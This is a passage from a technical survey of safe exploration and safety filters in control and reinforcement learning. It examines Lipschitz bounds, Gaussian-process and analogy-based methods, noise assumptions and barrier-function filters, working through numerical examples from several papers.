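A largest $n$ exists under the assumption that $\beta_n^2\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. When exploration ends, the agent can certify every policy that is safe under the true dynamics with a margin of $\epsilon$, apart from a short initial stretch in which it moves to the right starting state. The guarantee covers only policies that a continuous path of safe policies connects to one the agent could already certify. If unsafe policies separate two groups of safe ones, the agent can't safely learn its way from one group to the other.

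The safety part of this proof doesn't use $L$. The true dynamics are one of the candidates, and the agent only follows policies that are safe for all of them, so it is safe however fast errors could grow. When the agent updates its model partway through a plan, the rest of the old plan remains a safe way to return, because the new candidates are a subset of the old ones. If the designer chose $L$ too small, $\epsilon_d$ would be too small, and the agent would still be safe but might make trips from which it learns nothing.

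The learning part depends heavily on $L$. Prajapat and colleagues note that their bounds grow exponentially with the planning horizon when $L > 1$, but only polynomially if the closed loop contracts in a suitably weighted norm, so that $L < 1$.

One of the paper's test systems is a pendulum with 15-millisecond time steps, whose next angular velocity is $\omega - 0.147\sin\theta + 0.015\,\alpha$ for an angle $\theta$, an angular velocity $\omega$ and an action $\alpha$. If the actions are fixed in advance and distance is the larger of the differences in angle and angular velocity, then $L = 1.147$, and the sum over 31 steps is about 470. The proof requires $\epsilon$ to exceed $4\epsilon_d$ times this sum. For a margin of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent would have to narrow the band to about 0.00005 wherever it could safely go, although the noise can be as large as 0.001.

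With noise of that size, $\epsilon_d$ can't fall below $0.47\,L_w$, so $\epsilon$ is above about $890\,L_w$. The permitted angles span 3.28 radians. Unless $L_w$ is below about 0.002, no policy could keep a margin of $\epsilon$, and the exploration guarantee would be vacuous. A better choice of norm would reduce these numbers.

They also prove that, for the squared-exponential kernel, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon^2$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Their algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. However, the lower bound relies on an example whose dynamics don't depend on the state. Errors can't compound there, so the bound doesn't settle whether the exponential dependence on the horizon is necessary.

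### Where the final policy needs a Lipschitz constant

Exploring everything is wasteful if the agent has a particular task, so the second algorithm, SageDynX, stops exploring as soon as it has found a good enough policy. It compares the best reward any candidate would allow with a reward the agent can be sure of, and explores only while the gap is large. It also replans as soon as it has new data, without first returning to the safe set, but it always keeps a safe way back.

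When SageDynX stops, the agent returns to the safe set and carries out its final policy. Here safety does depend on $L$. The planner chose this policy for the best starting state in the safe set, and the agent has to steer there first with an imperfect model. It may miss the starting state by up to $(\epsilon_c + \tilde\eta)(1 + L + \dots + L^{m-1})$, where $m$ is the number of steps it takes to get there. During the final policy, this initial deviation can grow by another factor of $L$ at each step. The planner therefore keeps the policy away from the constraints by a margin $\epsilon'$, with

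$$\epsilon' > \max\{1, L_\pi\}\,\max\{1, L^{H}\}\,(\epsilon_c+\tilde\eta)\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}L^i,$$

where $H$ is now the length of the final policy and $m$ is the largest number of steps the agent could need to reach its start. If $L$ is too small, so is the margin, and an agent that explored without an accident could have one afterwards. A designer could avoid relying on $L$ by checking the whole final plan, from the agent's actual state, against every candidate model, as the agent does during exploration.

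### The car and the drone

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated racing car with four state variables and a simulated drone with six. The car had to follow a path around a track between two ellipses, and the drone had to fly a heart-shaped course within fixed limits on its position, angles and speeds. The car's dynamics model combined nine given features and the drone's combined 21, so the agents only had to learn the weight of each feature.

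One baseline used only the initial data. Another explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before attempting the task. Cumulative regret measured the total difference in position from an agent that knew the dynamics exactly. Over 10 runs, SageDynX had about a tenth of the baselines' regret in both tasks. It strayed from the ideal path at first to collect data, then followed it closely. The researchers observed no constraint violations. Planning took 32 milliseconds on average for the car, whose time steps were 60 milliseconds long, so the method could run in real time.

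The safety theorem doesn't cover these runs. A computer can't simulate every function in the band, so the planner draws a limited number of functions from the Gaussian process and looks for one sequence of actions that is safe for all of them. This planner comes from *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (2024) by Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, who argue that most other ways of approximating the possible states are too cautious or weaken the safety guarantee. According to *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), as Prajapat and colleagues cite it, a finite number of samples is enough if the planner tightens the constraints by a margin that depends on that number. The researchers left out this margin in the experiments and instead adjusted the number of samples until the approximation seemed good enough, settling on 15 for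 the car and the drone and 50 for the pendulum.

We can roughly estimate the risk by assuming that the true dynamics are one more random draw from the same Gaussian process. At a given step of a plan, each of the 16 functions (the 15 samples and the true dynamics) would then be equally likely to take the car furthest towards the outer edge of the track, so the true one would go further than all 15 samples with probability 1/16, or about 6%. With 50 samples, the probability is about 2%. Going further than the samples doesn't always mean leaving the track, and the car replans after every step, which gives it a chance to correct a small excess before it collides.

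## When outcomes are random

Bıyık et al. and Yang et al. assume deterministic dynamics, but a quadrotor in gusty wind may end up somewhere different each time it repeats an action.

Randomness undermines their rules in two ways. First, the agent can no longer determine an action's outcome from one observation. A robot that once jumped from 3 to 0 may land on 0.4 the next time, so it can't rely on a transition it has already seen to get home. Second, a bad outcome may be possible but too rare for the agent to have seen it. If an action leads into a crater once in a thousand tries on average, the agent needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of falling in and discovering the danger.

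### Bounded noise widens every ball

Suppose the next state is $x' = f(x,u) + w$, where the random disturbance $w$ is never larger than a known bound $\bar w$. If the agent has seen $(x_i,u_i)$ lead to $x_i'$, the next state from an untried pair lies in the ball

$$B\big(x_i',\; L\, d\big((x,u),(x_i,u_i)\big) + 2\bar w\big).$$

The noise bound appears twice because one disturbance affected the recorded transition and another will affect the next one. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) describes a version that adds the bound only once, because it estimates $f$ itself rather than the system's next state.

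In the earlier one-dimensional example with $L = 1$, the highest possible outcome at $x = 1$ was 1.5 and states above 1.6 were unsafe. With noise, the highest possible outcome becomes $1.5 + 2\bar w$, so the agent must exclude the action if $\bar w > 0.05$. In Muddy Jumper, if the two known jumps again landed on 0, the edge of the safe set approaches $4.5 - \bar w$ instead of 4.5.

The guarantee remains deterministic, and the safe set grows by the same rule as before. The initial safe set has to meet a stricter condition, because the agent needs actions that keep it there under every possible noise value. The agent also can't be sure of reaching a specific state to run an experiment.

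Repeating an action is now informative. With $\bar w = 0.1$, results of 0.42 and 0.58 from the same pair show that $f$ lies between 0.48 and 0.52, so the next result will lie between 0.38 and 0.62. More repetitions can narrow the interval for $f$ further, but the outcome set never becomes narrower than $2\bar w$. The interval shrinks faster when the noise comes close to its limits more often. If all noise values up to 0.1 in either direction are equally likely, 100 results leave an interval that is 0.004 wide on average. If the noise is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.025, values near the limits are rare and the interval is still about 0.07 wide. Huang and colleagues prove that the midpoint of the interval converges to $f$ everywhere as samples fill the space, if $L$ is large enough and the noise can come arbitrarily close to its limits.

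Overestimating the noise bound leaves uncertainty that more data cannot remove. In one illustration, the noise reaches 0.5 and the assumed bound is 0.7, so the interval stays at least 0.4 wide however much data the agent collects. If the bound is too low, the agent may prune the true outcome, just as it may when $L$ is too low. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) points out that data can only refute such assumptions, which happens when no Lipschitz function fits all the observations within the noise bound. The same paper lets the noise term cover jumps in $f$ that are small enough to fit within the bound. Recent work such as *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026) still assumes noise from a known bounded set.

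### Why unbounded noise rules out certainty

Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so any action could lead to any next state. Every action's outcome set is then the whole state space, and a rule that allows only actions that are certain to be safe excludes all of them.

Requiring only a high probability of staying safe forever doesn't help either. Suppose a controller returns a system to the middle of its safe region at every step, and the edges on both sides are five standard deviations of noise away. The system leaves the region with a probability of about 0.00000057 per step. The probability that it leaves at least once is 44% over a million steps and 99.7% over ten million. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) states more generally that unbounded disturbances eventually drive a system out of any bounded set with probability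 1. That paper, *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) and *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) therefore bound the probability of leaving the safe region within a fixed number of steps.

Prajapat and colleagues can guarantee safety indefinitely because they also assume that the noise is bounded, so no disturbance can cause a violation as long as their confidence band is valid. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) allows Gaussian noise, but it uses constrained Markov decision processes, which usually limit the expected total violation instead of forbidding violations.

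### Learning from analogous actions

If there are finitely many states, the agent can learn which next states are possible instead of assuming a noise bound. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter propose a method for this called Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). Their motivating example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The agent knows the reward for every state-action pair, and a negative reward marks the pair as dangerous. It doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't tell which actions with non-negative rewards lead to states where every action is dangerous.

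Write $P(x' \mid z)$ for the probability that the pair $z$ leads to $x'$. The designer supplies two functions. The first, $\alpha$, matches each next state of one pair with a next state of another. For the tightropes, it matches "one step further along the practice rope" with "one step further along the real rope". The second, $\Delta$, limits how much the probabilities differ after this matching:

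$$\sum_{x'} \big| P(x' \mid z) - P(\alpha(x') \mid \tilde z) \big| \;\le\; \Delta(z, \tilde z).$$

If the walker moves in the same way on both ropes, $\Delta$ is 0. This bound replaces $L$ times the distance, and the two pairs can be any distance apart. The matching is essential because without it, two deterministic actions that lead to different states have next-state probabilities that differ by a total of 2, the largest possible amount, even if those states are neighbours.

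After $n(z)$ tries of a pair, the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by a total of at most

$$\hat\varepsilon(z) = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\big[\ln(2^{|X|} - 2) - \ln \delta_T\big]}{n(z)}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta_T$, where $|X|$ is the number of states. By the triangle inequality, the agent can transfer this interval to any other pair if it adds $\Delta$. ASE therefore gives each pair the width

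$$\varepsilon(z) = \min_{\tilde z}\big\{ \hat\varepsilon(\tilde z) + \Delta(z, \tilde z) \big\}$$

and takes its estimated probabilities from the pair $\tilde z$ that achieves the minimum. If a practice step has a width of 0.06 and $\Delta$ is 0.05, the agent knows the probabilities for the real step to within 0.11 without having taken it. ASE uses only the single best pair and doesn't pool the data from several similar ones.

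### Deciding that an outcome is impossible

An estimate of zero doesn't prove that an outcome is impossible, since the true probability could be tiny. ASE therefore assumes a known number $\tau > 0$ such that every nonzero transition probability is at least $\tau$. If the estimated probability of a next state is zero and the width is below $\tau$, the true probability is below $\tau$, so it must be zero. The agent then prunes that next state.

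For the safe set, ASE uses a stricter threshold and considers only pairs with a width below $\tau/2$. The grid world in the experiments has 149 safe states, and its rarest outcomes have a probability of 0.3. Even if $\tau$ is exactly 0.3, the formula requires trying a single pair more than 9,000 times to meet this threshold.

Most of that effort is unnecessary for safety. An outcome with probability 0.3 goes unseen in $n$ tries with probability $0.7^n$. With eight actions in each of the 149 states and at most three outcomes for each pair, 32 tries per pair would reveal every possible outcome with an overall probability above 95%. The intervals take much longer because they also measure how likely each outcome is, which the agent needs to know to earn a high reward but not to find out where it might land.

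The choice of $\tau$ carries the same danger as the choice of $L$. If a rover has a 1% chance of sliding into a crater and the designer sets $\tau$ to 5%, the agent may prune the slide as impossible before it has happened. No amount of data from safe pairs would reveal the error. A lower $\tau$ is more cautious but requires many more tries, because the number of tries in the formula grows with $1/\tau^2$.

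### Keeping a way back

ASE starts from a safe set of pairs within which the agent can travel between any two states. To enlarge it, the algorithm collects all other pairs that have a narrow enough interval and a nonnegative reward, and then excludes candidates in three passes:

1. It drops pairs that the agent could not reach from the safe set through other candidates.
2. It drops pairs from which the agent has no chance of getting back to the safe set.
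3. It drops pairs that might lead to a state with no action left in the safe set or among the candidates.

Each pass can invalidate pairs that an earlier one accepted, so ASE repeats all three until nothing changes and then adds the remaining pairs to the safe set.

The second pass requires only some chance of return. This is enough because the third pass ensures that an agent choosing from these pairs never reaches a state without a safe action, so it can keep trying. If each attempt to return succeeds with probability 0.4 and a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was, the probability that it is still there after ten attempts is only 0.6%. With finitely many states, the agent eventually returns with probability 1, although no fixed number of steps is certain to be enough.

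Only the third pass is needed to avoid danger. Roderick and colleagues require a way back because of what they call safe islands, regions where the agent could stay unharmed forever but knows no safe way out. If a safe exit exists but the island has no similar pairs to practise on, the agent may never learn to use the exit and would miss the rewards elsewhere.

ASE tries to enlarge the safe set only in directions that could lead to more reward. It computes the policy that would earn the most reward if the uncertain probabilities were as favourable as the data allow. If that policy stays inside the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent tries state-action pairs inside the set that are similar to the policy's first steps outside it and to the possible routes back. If the set contains no suitable pairs, the agent rules those steps out and plans again.

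### What the theorem promises

With probability at least $1-\delta$, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and it acts nearly optimally in all but a limited number of steps. Acting nearly optimally means that its expected future reward is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best policy confined to state-action pairs with a safe way back. The number of steps in which ASE falls short of this is at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\tau$ and a few other quantities.

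The risk $\delta$ doesn't build up over time because the agent stops updating a pair's interval after $m$ tries. It therefore relies on finitely many intervals, and if they are all correct, every action it takes is safe.

The safety guarantee requires the initial safe set, the known rewards, valid functions $\alpha$ and $\Delta$, and a valid $\tau$. The efficiency guarantee also requires that the agent can travel between states in polynomial time. In addition, whenever a safe step leads out of the current set, the set must contain state-action pairs within $\Delta \le \tau/4$ of those on a route back.

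Roderick and colleagues say they don't intend the sample bound to be tight, and it is far too large to be practical. The number of tries per pair, $m$, grows at least as fast as $|X|H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps that matter for planning. For 149 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 30 trillion tries per pair, ignoring constant factors.

### Islands and platforms

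The first test environment is a grid with a central 7-by-7 island and four 5-by-5 islands around it. One-cell-wide strips of dangerous cells separate the islands. The agent can move one cell or jump two, and 60% of the time it slips sideways, with equal probability to either side. Two state-action pairs count as exactly alike if they have the same action and their states are within five cells of each other, so the agent can practise jumping in the middle of the island before it jumps across a strip.

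The second is a platform game with sand, ice and concrete. Jumps from concrete are always high, jumps from sand are always low, and jumps from ice are equally likely to be high or low. Two actions count as alike if the agent takes both from the same type of surface or both in the air. The goal lies across gaps that the agent can cross only by jumping from concrete.

The unsafe baselines were MBIE, which follows the same kind of optimistic policy as ASE but without the safety checks; R-Max, which explores everything; and $\epsilon$-greedy, which sometimes acts at random. All three also used the analogies. The table gives the average number of unsafe states each entered.

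| | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| $\epsilon$-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

Roderick and colleagues also built safe versions of R-Max and $\epsilon$-greedy that could act only within ASE's safe set, and a version of ASE that expanded the set in all directions. None of these entered an unsafe state either. Over five trials, ASE took far fewer suboptimal actions than any of them before it settled on a good policy. In the platform game, ASE practised only on the right-hand part of the first island, next to the gap, whereas safe R-Max explored the whole island.

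The zeros show that the algorithm works when its analogies are exact, as they were in both environments, but neither environment included an analogy that was slightly wrong. If a designer had treated ice and concrete as the same surface, the agent might have landed in a gap on half of its jumps from ice.

An agent doesn't need $\tau$ or analogies between actions if it already has the probabilities of each action's outcomes. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that has the probability of each next state but doesn't know which states are safe. As in SafeMDP, the robot learns a safety score with a Gaussian process. It enters a new state only if it can get there and back without any risk of slipping outside the states it believes to be safe.

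### Learning the probability of staying safe

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) allow unbounded noise and accept the risk it brings. Their system moves continuously under Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of normally distributed noise. The agent judges each control as a whole. A control is a rule for steering the system from its start until a time $T$, described by a short list of numbers $\theta$.

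For each control and time, the agent learns the probability $s(\theta,t)$ that the system is in the safe region and the probability $r(\theta,t)$ that it is somewhere from which a reset is possible. A reset returns the system to a fresh random starting state. The agent may use a control until time $T$ if

$$\inf_{t \le T} s(\theta,t) \ge 1-\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(\theta,T) \ge 1-\xi.$$

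To estimate the two probabilities, the agent runs the same control many times and records where the system is at a chosen time. It then fits smooth functions of $\theta$ and $t$ to the results, with a margin of error that grows with distance from the controls already tried, as in a Gaussian process. It excludes a control if the lower bound on either probability falls below the threshold, then tries the remaining control it is most uncertain about. Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't need an outcome set, because the agent can judge a new control directly if similar controls have similar probabilities of staying safe.

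The first condition limits the probability of being outside the safe region at any one moment, not the probability of ever leaving it. Suppose a tenth of all runs leave the region briefly during the first second, a different tenth during the next second, and so on for ten seconds. At every moment at least 90% of runs are inside, so the control passes with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, although every run leaves the region once. Even at a single moment, about 20 of 200 runs may be outside the region at this threshold.

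They prove that, with high probability, every control the agent tries meets both conditions and exploration ends after finitely many rounds. For very smooth dynamics, reducing the final uncertainty to $\eta$ takes on the order of $\eta^{-3}$ rounds, if the number of runs per control is at least on the order of the number of rounds cubed. Halving $\eta$ could then take 8 times as many controls and 512 times as many runs of each.

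The experiments tested the method on a simulated object moving in a square, with strong turbulence around one point and a reset region around the start. The agent tried 1,000 controls at each of several thresholds, and each experiment took less than 32 minutes. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned probabilities over 1,000 predictions.

| $\varepsilon = \xi$ | Error in safety probability | Error in reset probability |
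|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.370 |
| No limit | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A squared error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, but it probably comes from predictions that are too cautious. The fitted functions fall to zero far from the data, so the agent treats controls far from any it has tried as certain to fail. Predicting 0 when the true probability is 0.84 gives a squared error of 0.70. With strict thresholds, then, the agent learned little about most of the controls. The experiment is a limited test of safety because the researchers also clipped the controls to keep the object inside the safe region.

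### What the designer has to supply

The methods need different facts in advance:

| | Balls with bounded noise | ASE | Brogat-Motte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | A set the agent can stay in despite the noise | A safe set with routes between all its states | At least one control that is safe enough and one that ends in the reset region often enough |
| What links untried actions to tried ones | $L$ | $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ | Smoothness, with bounds on two function-space norms |
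| Limit on the randomness | $\bar w$ | $\tau$ | Covered by the smoothness assumption |
| Way back | The agent finds it | The agent finds it | Somebody provides a reset |
| Guarantee | Deterministic | Safe throughout with probability $1-\delta$ | With high probability, each control is safe at each moment with probability $1-\varepsilon$ |

The norm bounds in the last column raise the same problem as in the Gaussian-process methods. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest overestimating the bounds if necessary, which keeps the agent safe but slows it down.

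ASE's $\tau$ is easy to justify in a game, where the designer knows the rules, but much harder to justify for a physical machine. The strength of a gust varies continuously, so if the designer divides the possible landing points into small cells, some cells will have a probability close to zero, and finer cells make the problem worse. A noise bound doesn't depend on the grid, and an engineer may be able to derive one from the strongest wind in which the machine is allowed to fly. If neither number is credible, the designer has to decide how many unsafe runs are acceptable, and may decide not to explore at all if the machine can't survive even one crash.

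## Safety filters built from sampled transitions

A safety filter separates the safety check from the agent's choice of action, which the methods so far combine. Any controller can propose an action, and the filter replaces it if it fails a safety test. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system in a safe set, and a rule for intervening. Some filters switch to the fallback when the test fails, which can make the machine jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set. Others look for the smallest change to the proposed action that would pass the test.

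Two designs from late 2025 build the parts of a safety filter from sampled transitions and Lipschitz constants. One uses a single constant for the whole region and does nearly all its computation in advance. The other measures new constants at every step while the machine is running.

### A function that marks the safe set

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, describe the safe set with a barrier function $W$, which is zero or negative at safe states and positive elsewhere. For every state $x$ in the region, some action $u$ must satisfy

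$$W\big(f(x,u)\big) \le \gamma\, W(x),$$

where $\gamma \ge 0$ can vary from place to place. If $W(x) \le 0$, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the next state is safe too, and the agent can stay in the set forever. Outside the set, a large enough $\gamma$ makes the condition easy to meet. Unlike a Lyapunov function, $W$ doesn't have to fall at every step. It only has to stay at or below zero.

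The agent doesn't know $f$, so it can check this condition only where it has data. Strong and colleagues use the sampled states as the corners of a mesh, made of triangles if there are two state variables and of their higher-dimensional equivalents, called simplices, if there are more. $W$ has one value at each corner and is linear in between. At each corner $x_j$ of simplex $i$, with sampled action $u_j$ and next state $x_j'$, they require

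$$W(x_j') - \gamma_i W(x_j) + b\,L\,c_i < 0,$$

where $b$ is the steepest slope of $W$ and $c_i$ is the largest distance between any two of the simplex's sampled state-action pairs.

The term $bLc_i$ extends the test to the states between the samples, as the margin does in the grid check of Berkenkamp and colleagues. Any state in the simplex is a weighted average of its corners. If the agent takes the same weighted average of the corners' actions, the resulting state-action pair is within $c_i$ of each sampled pair. Its next state is therefore within $Lc_i$ of each sampled next state, and $W$ differs by at most $bLc_i$ between the two. Averaging the corners' inequalities gives the barrier condition for the state in between.

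For example, let $f(x) = 0.9x$ and $W(x) = |x| - 0.8$, so the proposed safe set is $[-0.8, 0.8]$. Here $b = 1$ and $L = 0.9$. At $x = 0.8$, $W$ is 0 and the next state is 0.72, where $W$ is $-0.08$. The test fails if the samples are 0.1 apart, which gives a margin of 0.09, but passes if they are 0.05 apart, which gives a margin of 0.045.

States on the boundary of the safe set have to move inwards by more than about $Lc_i$ in one step. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can therefore find only sets that contract at the boundary. For instance, a system that circles a point at a constant distance never leaves the disc it starts on, but no number of samples would certify that disc.

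### Finding the function without a model

The unknowns are the value of $W$ at each sample and the value of $\gamma$ on each simplex. The tests multiply these unknowns together, which makes the optimization problem nonconvex, so the algorithm solves a series of convex approximations. It starts with a negative $W$ at every sample whose next state stays in the region and a positive $W$ at the others. It first allows the tests to fail by some amount, then reduces these amounts to zero. It then lowers the remaining positive values of $W$ to enlarge the safe set. The only information about $f$ comes from the sampled transitions and $L$.

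This gives a safe set and an action for every state in it, but Strong and colleagues don't test a filter that uses them. Building one would be straightforward. The averaged action is the fallback. For the monitor, take a proposed pair $(x,u)$ and a nearby sample $(x_i,u_i,x_i')$, and accept the action if

$$W(x_i') + b\,L\,d\big((x,u),(x_i,u_i)\big) \le 0.$$

This check needs no model either, as long as the ball of possible next states lies inside the sampled region.

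The theorem has a gap at the edge of that region. Suppose the states lie between $-1$ and 1, and the samples at $-1$, 0 and 1 all lead to 0.9. If $W$ is $-1$ at all three samples, its slope is zero, so the margin is zero and every test passes with $\gamma = 0.5$. But with $L = 1$, the next state from 0.5 could be 1.4, which is outside the region. The proof assumes that $W$ changes by at most $b$ per unit of distance, but $W$ jumps to a positive value at the edge. One remedy is to accept a sampled next state only if it is more than $Lc_i$ inside the edge. In the published experiments, the gap makes no difference for the linear systems and could make a difference of less than 0.001 for the nonlinear one.

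The certified set only fills the spaces between states where actions have already been tried, so it can never extend beyond the samples. The ball method of Bıyık and colleagues, by contrast, can certify states that the agent has never visited. In the experiments, the samples covered the whole region, including states from which the system goes on to break a constraint. Such samples would have to come from a simulator or from a machine that can survive mistakes.

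### How many samples the margin requires

Suppose the available actions can move every boundary state at least a distance $r$ inwards. The samples must then be close enough that $Lc < r$. On a grid with spacing $s$ in $n$ dimensions, the diagonal of a cell is $s\sqrt n$, so the spacing must be below $r/(L\sqrt n)$. A region with sides of length $D$ needs roughly

$$N \approx \left(\frac{D\,L\,\sqrt n}{r}\right)^{n}$$

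sampled states. The table uses $D = 2$ and $r = 0.1$.

| State variables | $L = 1$ | $L = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 42,000 | 330,000 |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 41 million |
| 6 | 14 billion | 880 billion |
| 10 | $10^{18}$ | $10^{21}$ |

Doubling $L$ multiplies the number of samples by $2^n$. Overestimating $L$ by a factor of two therefore requires 4 times as many samples with two state variables, but 1,024 times as many with ten. Trying several actions in each state further multiplies the number of transitions by the number of actions tried.

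A uniform grid uses more samples than it needs, because states deep inside the safe set can tolerate a larger margin. To verify a barrier function for known dynamics, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, divide the safe set into bands according to the function's value and sample the inner bands more sparsely. In a two-dimensional example, this reduced the number of samples from 2.1–2.8 million to 110,000–270,000, depending on the settings, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension. They estimated the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics from sampled slopes, which they acknowledge gives only a lower bound, so the example doesn't provide a deterministic guarantee.

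Strong and colleagues' mesh can also be finer in some places than in others, and they tried adding samples where the tests failed and along the boundary. This run used 453 transitions, while a uniform grid on the same system used 441, so it isn't evidence that placing samples this way reduces the number needed.

### Three systems with two state variables

| | Linear, no action | Nonlinear, no action | Linear, with an action |
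|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 0.58 | 4.05 | 0.58 for the state, 1 for the action |
| Spacing of the states | 0.0625 | 0.02 | 0.0625 |
| Transitions | 441 | 10,201 | 9,261 |
| Rounds to find a valid set | 34 | 12 | 10 |
| Further rounds to enlarge it | 9,966 | 66 | 13 |

The researchers knew the equations, so the constants are valid. For the nonlinear system, the steepest slope in the region is about 4.03, just below the constant of 4.05 they used. Its boundary states have to move about 0.11 inwards at each step, in a region 2 units wide. The safe set was still larger than the one they obtained from the Lyapunov function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, though this is a modest standard because that function can only produce discs.

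In the third system, the agent could choose among 21 sampled actions in each state, and the safe set came close to the largest possible one. From the equations, the largest possible set is the whole square except for one corner, or about 85% of the area. From every state in it, the agent can bring the second state variable to zero in one step. The experiment shows that the method can handle actions, but not how well it would work if the actions were only just strong enough.

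Each round took between 1 and 110 seconds. At one second each, the 10,000 rounds for the first system would take nearly three hours. The nonlinear system has 20,000 triangles and therefore 60,000 matrix constraints in each round. Strong and colleagues say that the standard way of building the mesh becomes difficult above six dimensions, although newer methods can handle up to 17. These computations don't slow the machine down later, when it only has to find the simplex containing its current state.

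### A filter that measures slopes as it goes

In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025) want a filter fast enough for a flexible aircraft wing in turbulence. The wing has five state variables: its vertical displacement (plunge), its pitch angle, the velocities of both, and the angle of a flap. The controller sends the flap a command 1,000 times a second, and each command takes 8 milliseconds to have an effect.

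The controller is trained in simulation. For each combination of state and gust, model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model and respects the constraints, supplies a lowest and a highest safe command. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then chooses a command between the two. Every command in this range is safe under the assumption that a larger command always pushes each state variable in the same direction. The resulting safe transitions $(\bar x, \bar u, \bar x')$ are stored in a database.

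In flight, the current state $x$ will usually lie between stored ones. The controller averages the actions of nearby stored states, giving more weight to closer ones, to get an action $u^*$. For each neighbour and each state variable $i$, the filter then calculates

$$\delta_i = (1 + T L_i)\,|x_i - \bar x_i| + T L_u\, \|u^* - \bar u\|,$$

where $T$ is the time step, and $L_i$ and $L_u$ describe how strongly the system's rate of change responds to state variable $i$ and to the action. This is meant to limit how far the next state can be from the neighbour's stored next state. The filter accepts $u^*$ if every $\delta_i$ is no larger than the distance between $\bar x_i'$ and the edge of the safe range. Otherwise, the controller uses a cautious default command or retrains on the current state.

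The constants are local, so the filter recalculates them at every step. It changes each state variable and the action by a tiny amount and divides the resulting change in the state's derivative by that amount. For the wing, this takes about seven evaluations of the dynamics per step. According to the paper, the filter needs no access to a model in flight, but these evaluations require a model. Without one, the filter would have to estimate the slopes from stored transitions.

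### Why a local slope is not enough

A slope measured at one state describes $f$ only near that state, but the filter needs a limit that holds all the way to the neighbour. In Muddy Jumper, suppose the robot is at 2.9, on firm ground, and the filter checks a full jump of $-12$. Its database contains the same jump from position 5, in the mud, where the robot landed on $-3$. At 2.9, a tiny change in position changes the landing point by the same amount, so the local slope is 1. The two positions are 2.1 apart, so using this slope as the Lipschitz constant would put the landing point between $-5.1$ and $-0.9$, from where the robot can return. But the mud shortened the stored jump, and on firm ground the robot lands on $-9.1$, where it is stuck. With the valid constant of 3, the landing point could be anywhere between $-9.3$ and 3.3, so the filter would reject the jump.

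With the earlier limit $C$ on how quickly the slope changes, a neighbour at distance $r$ can add at most $Cr^2/2$ to the deviation that the local slope predicts, so the error is smaller when neighbours are closer. Kostelac and colleagues do not include this term. They call their local constants practical bounds and leave global estimation to future work.

The formula for $\delta_i$ leaves out the other state variables, so it would be invalid even with correct global constants. Suppose the wing and a stored neighbour have the same plunge and command, but their plunge velocities differ by 0.1 metres per second. The formula gives $\delta_i = 0$ for the plunge, yet after one millisecond the two plunges differ by 0.1 millimetres. A valid bound would add a term for every state variable that affects the one being bounded.

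The formula also compares two next states under the same gust, but the stored transition came from a simulated gust and the wing will meet a different one. The filter should therefore allow for the largest difference between two gusts, just as the balls of possible next states widen to allow for bounded noise.

According to Wang and colleagues, a filter keeps a system safe indefinitely only if its fallback after rejecting a command can hold the system in the safe set. Kostelac and colleagues don't prove this for either the default command or retraining, and retraining would have to finish within a millisecond to be ready for the next command. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, which the formula for $\delta_i$ doesn't include.

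### The wing in turbulence

Kostelac and colleagues simulated 1,000 flights of 10 seconds each, with random gusts during the first five seconds. They compared the combined controller with model predictive control alone and reinforcement learning alone.

| Average over 1,000 runs | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning | Combined, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest plunge (mm) | 8.0 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
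| Time for plunge to settle (s) | 2.47 | 3.77 | 2.02 |
| Largest angle of attack (degrees) | 2.28 | 2.18 | 1.73 |
| Time for angle of attack to settle (s) | 0.83 | 2.73 | 0.98 |
| Large plunge swings per run | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Median change in flap command (% of maximum) | 0.6 | 100 | 3.4 |

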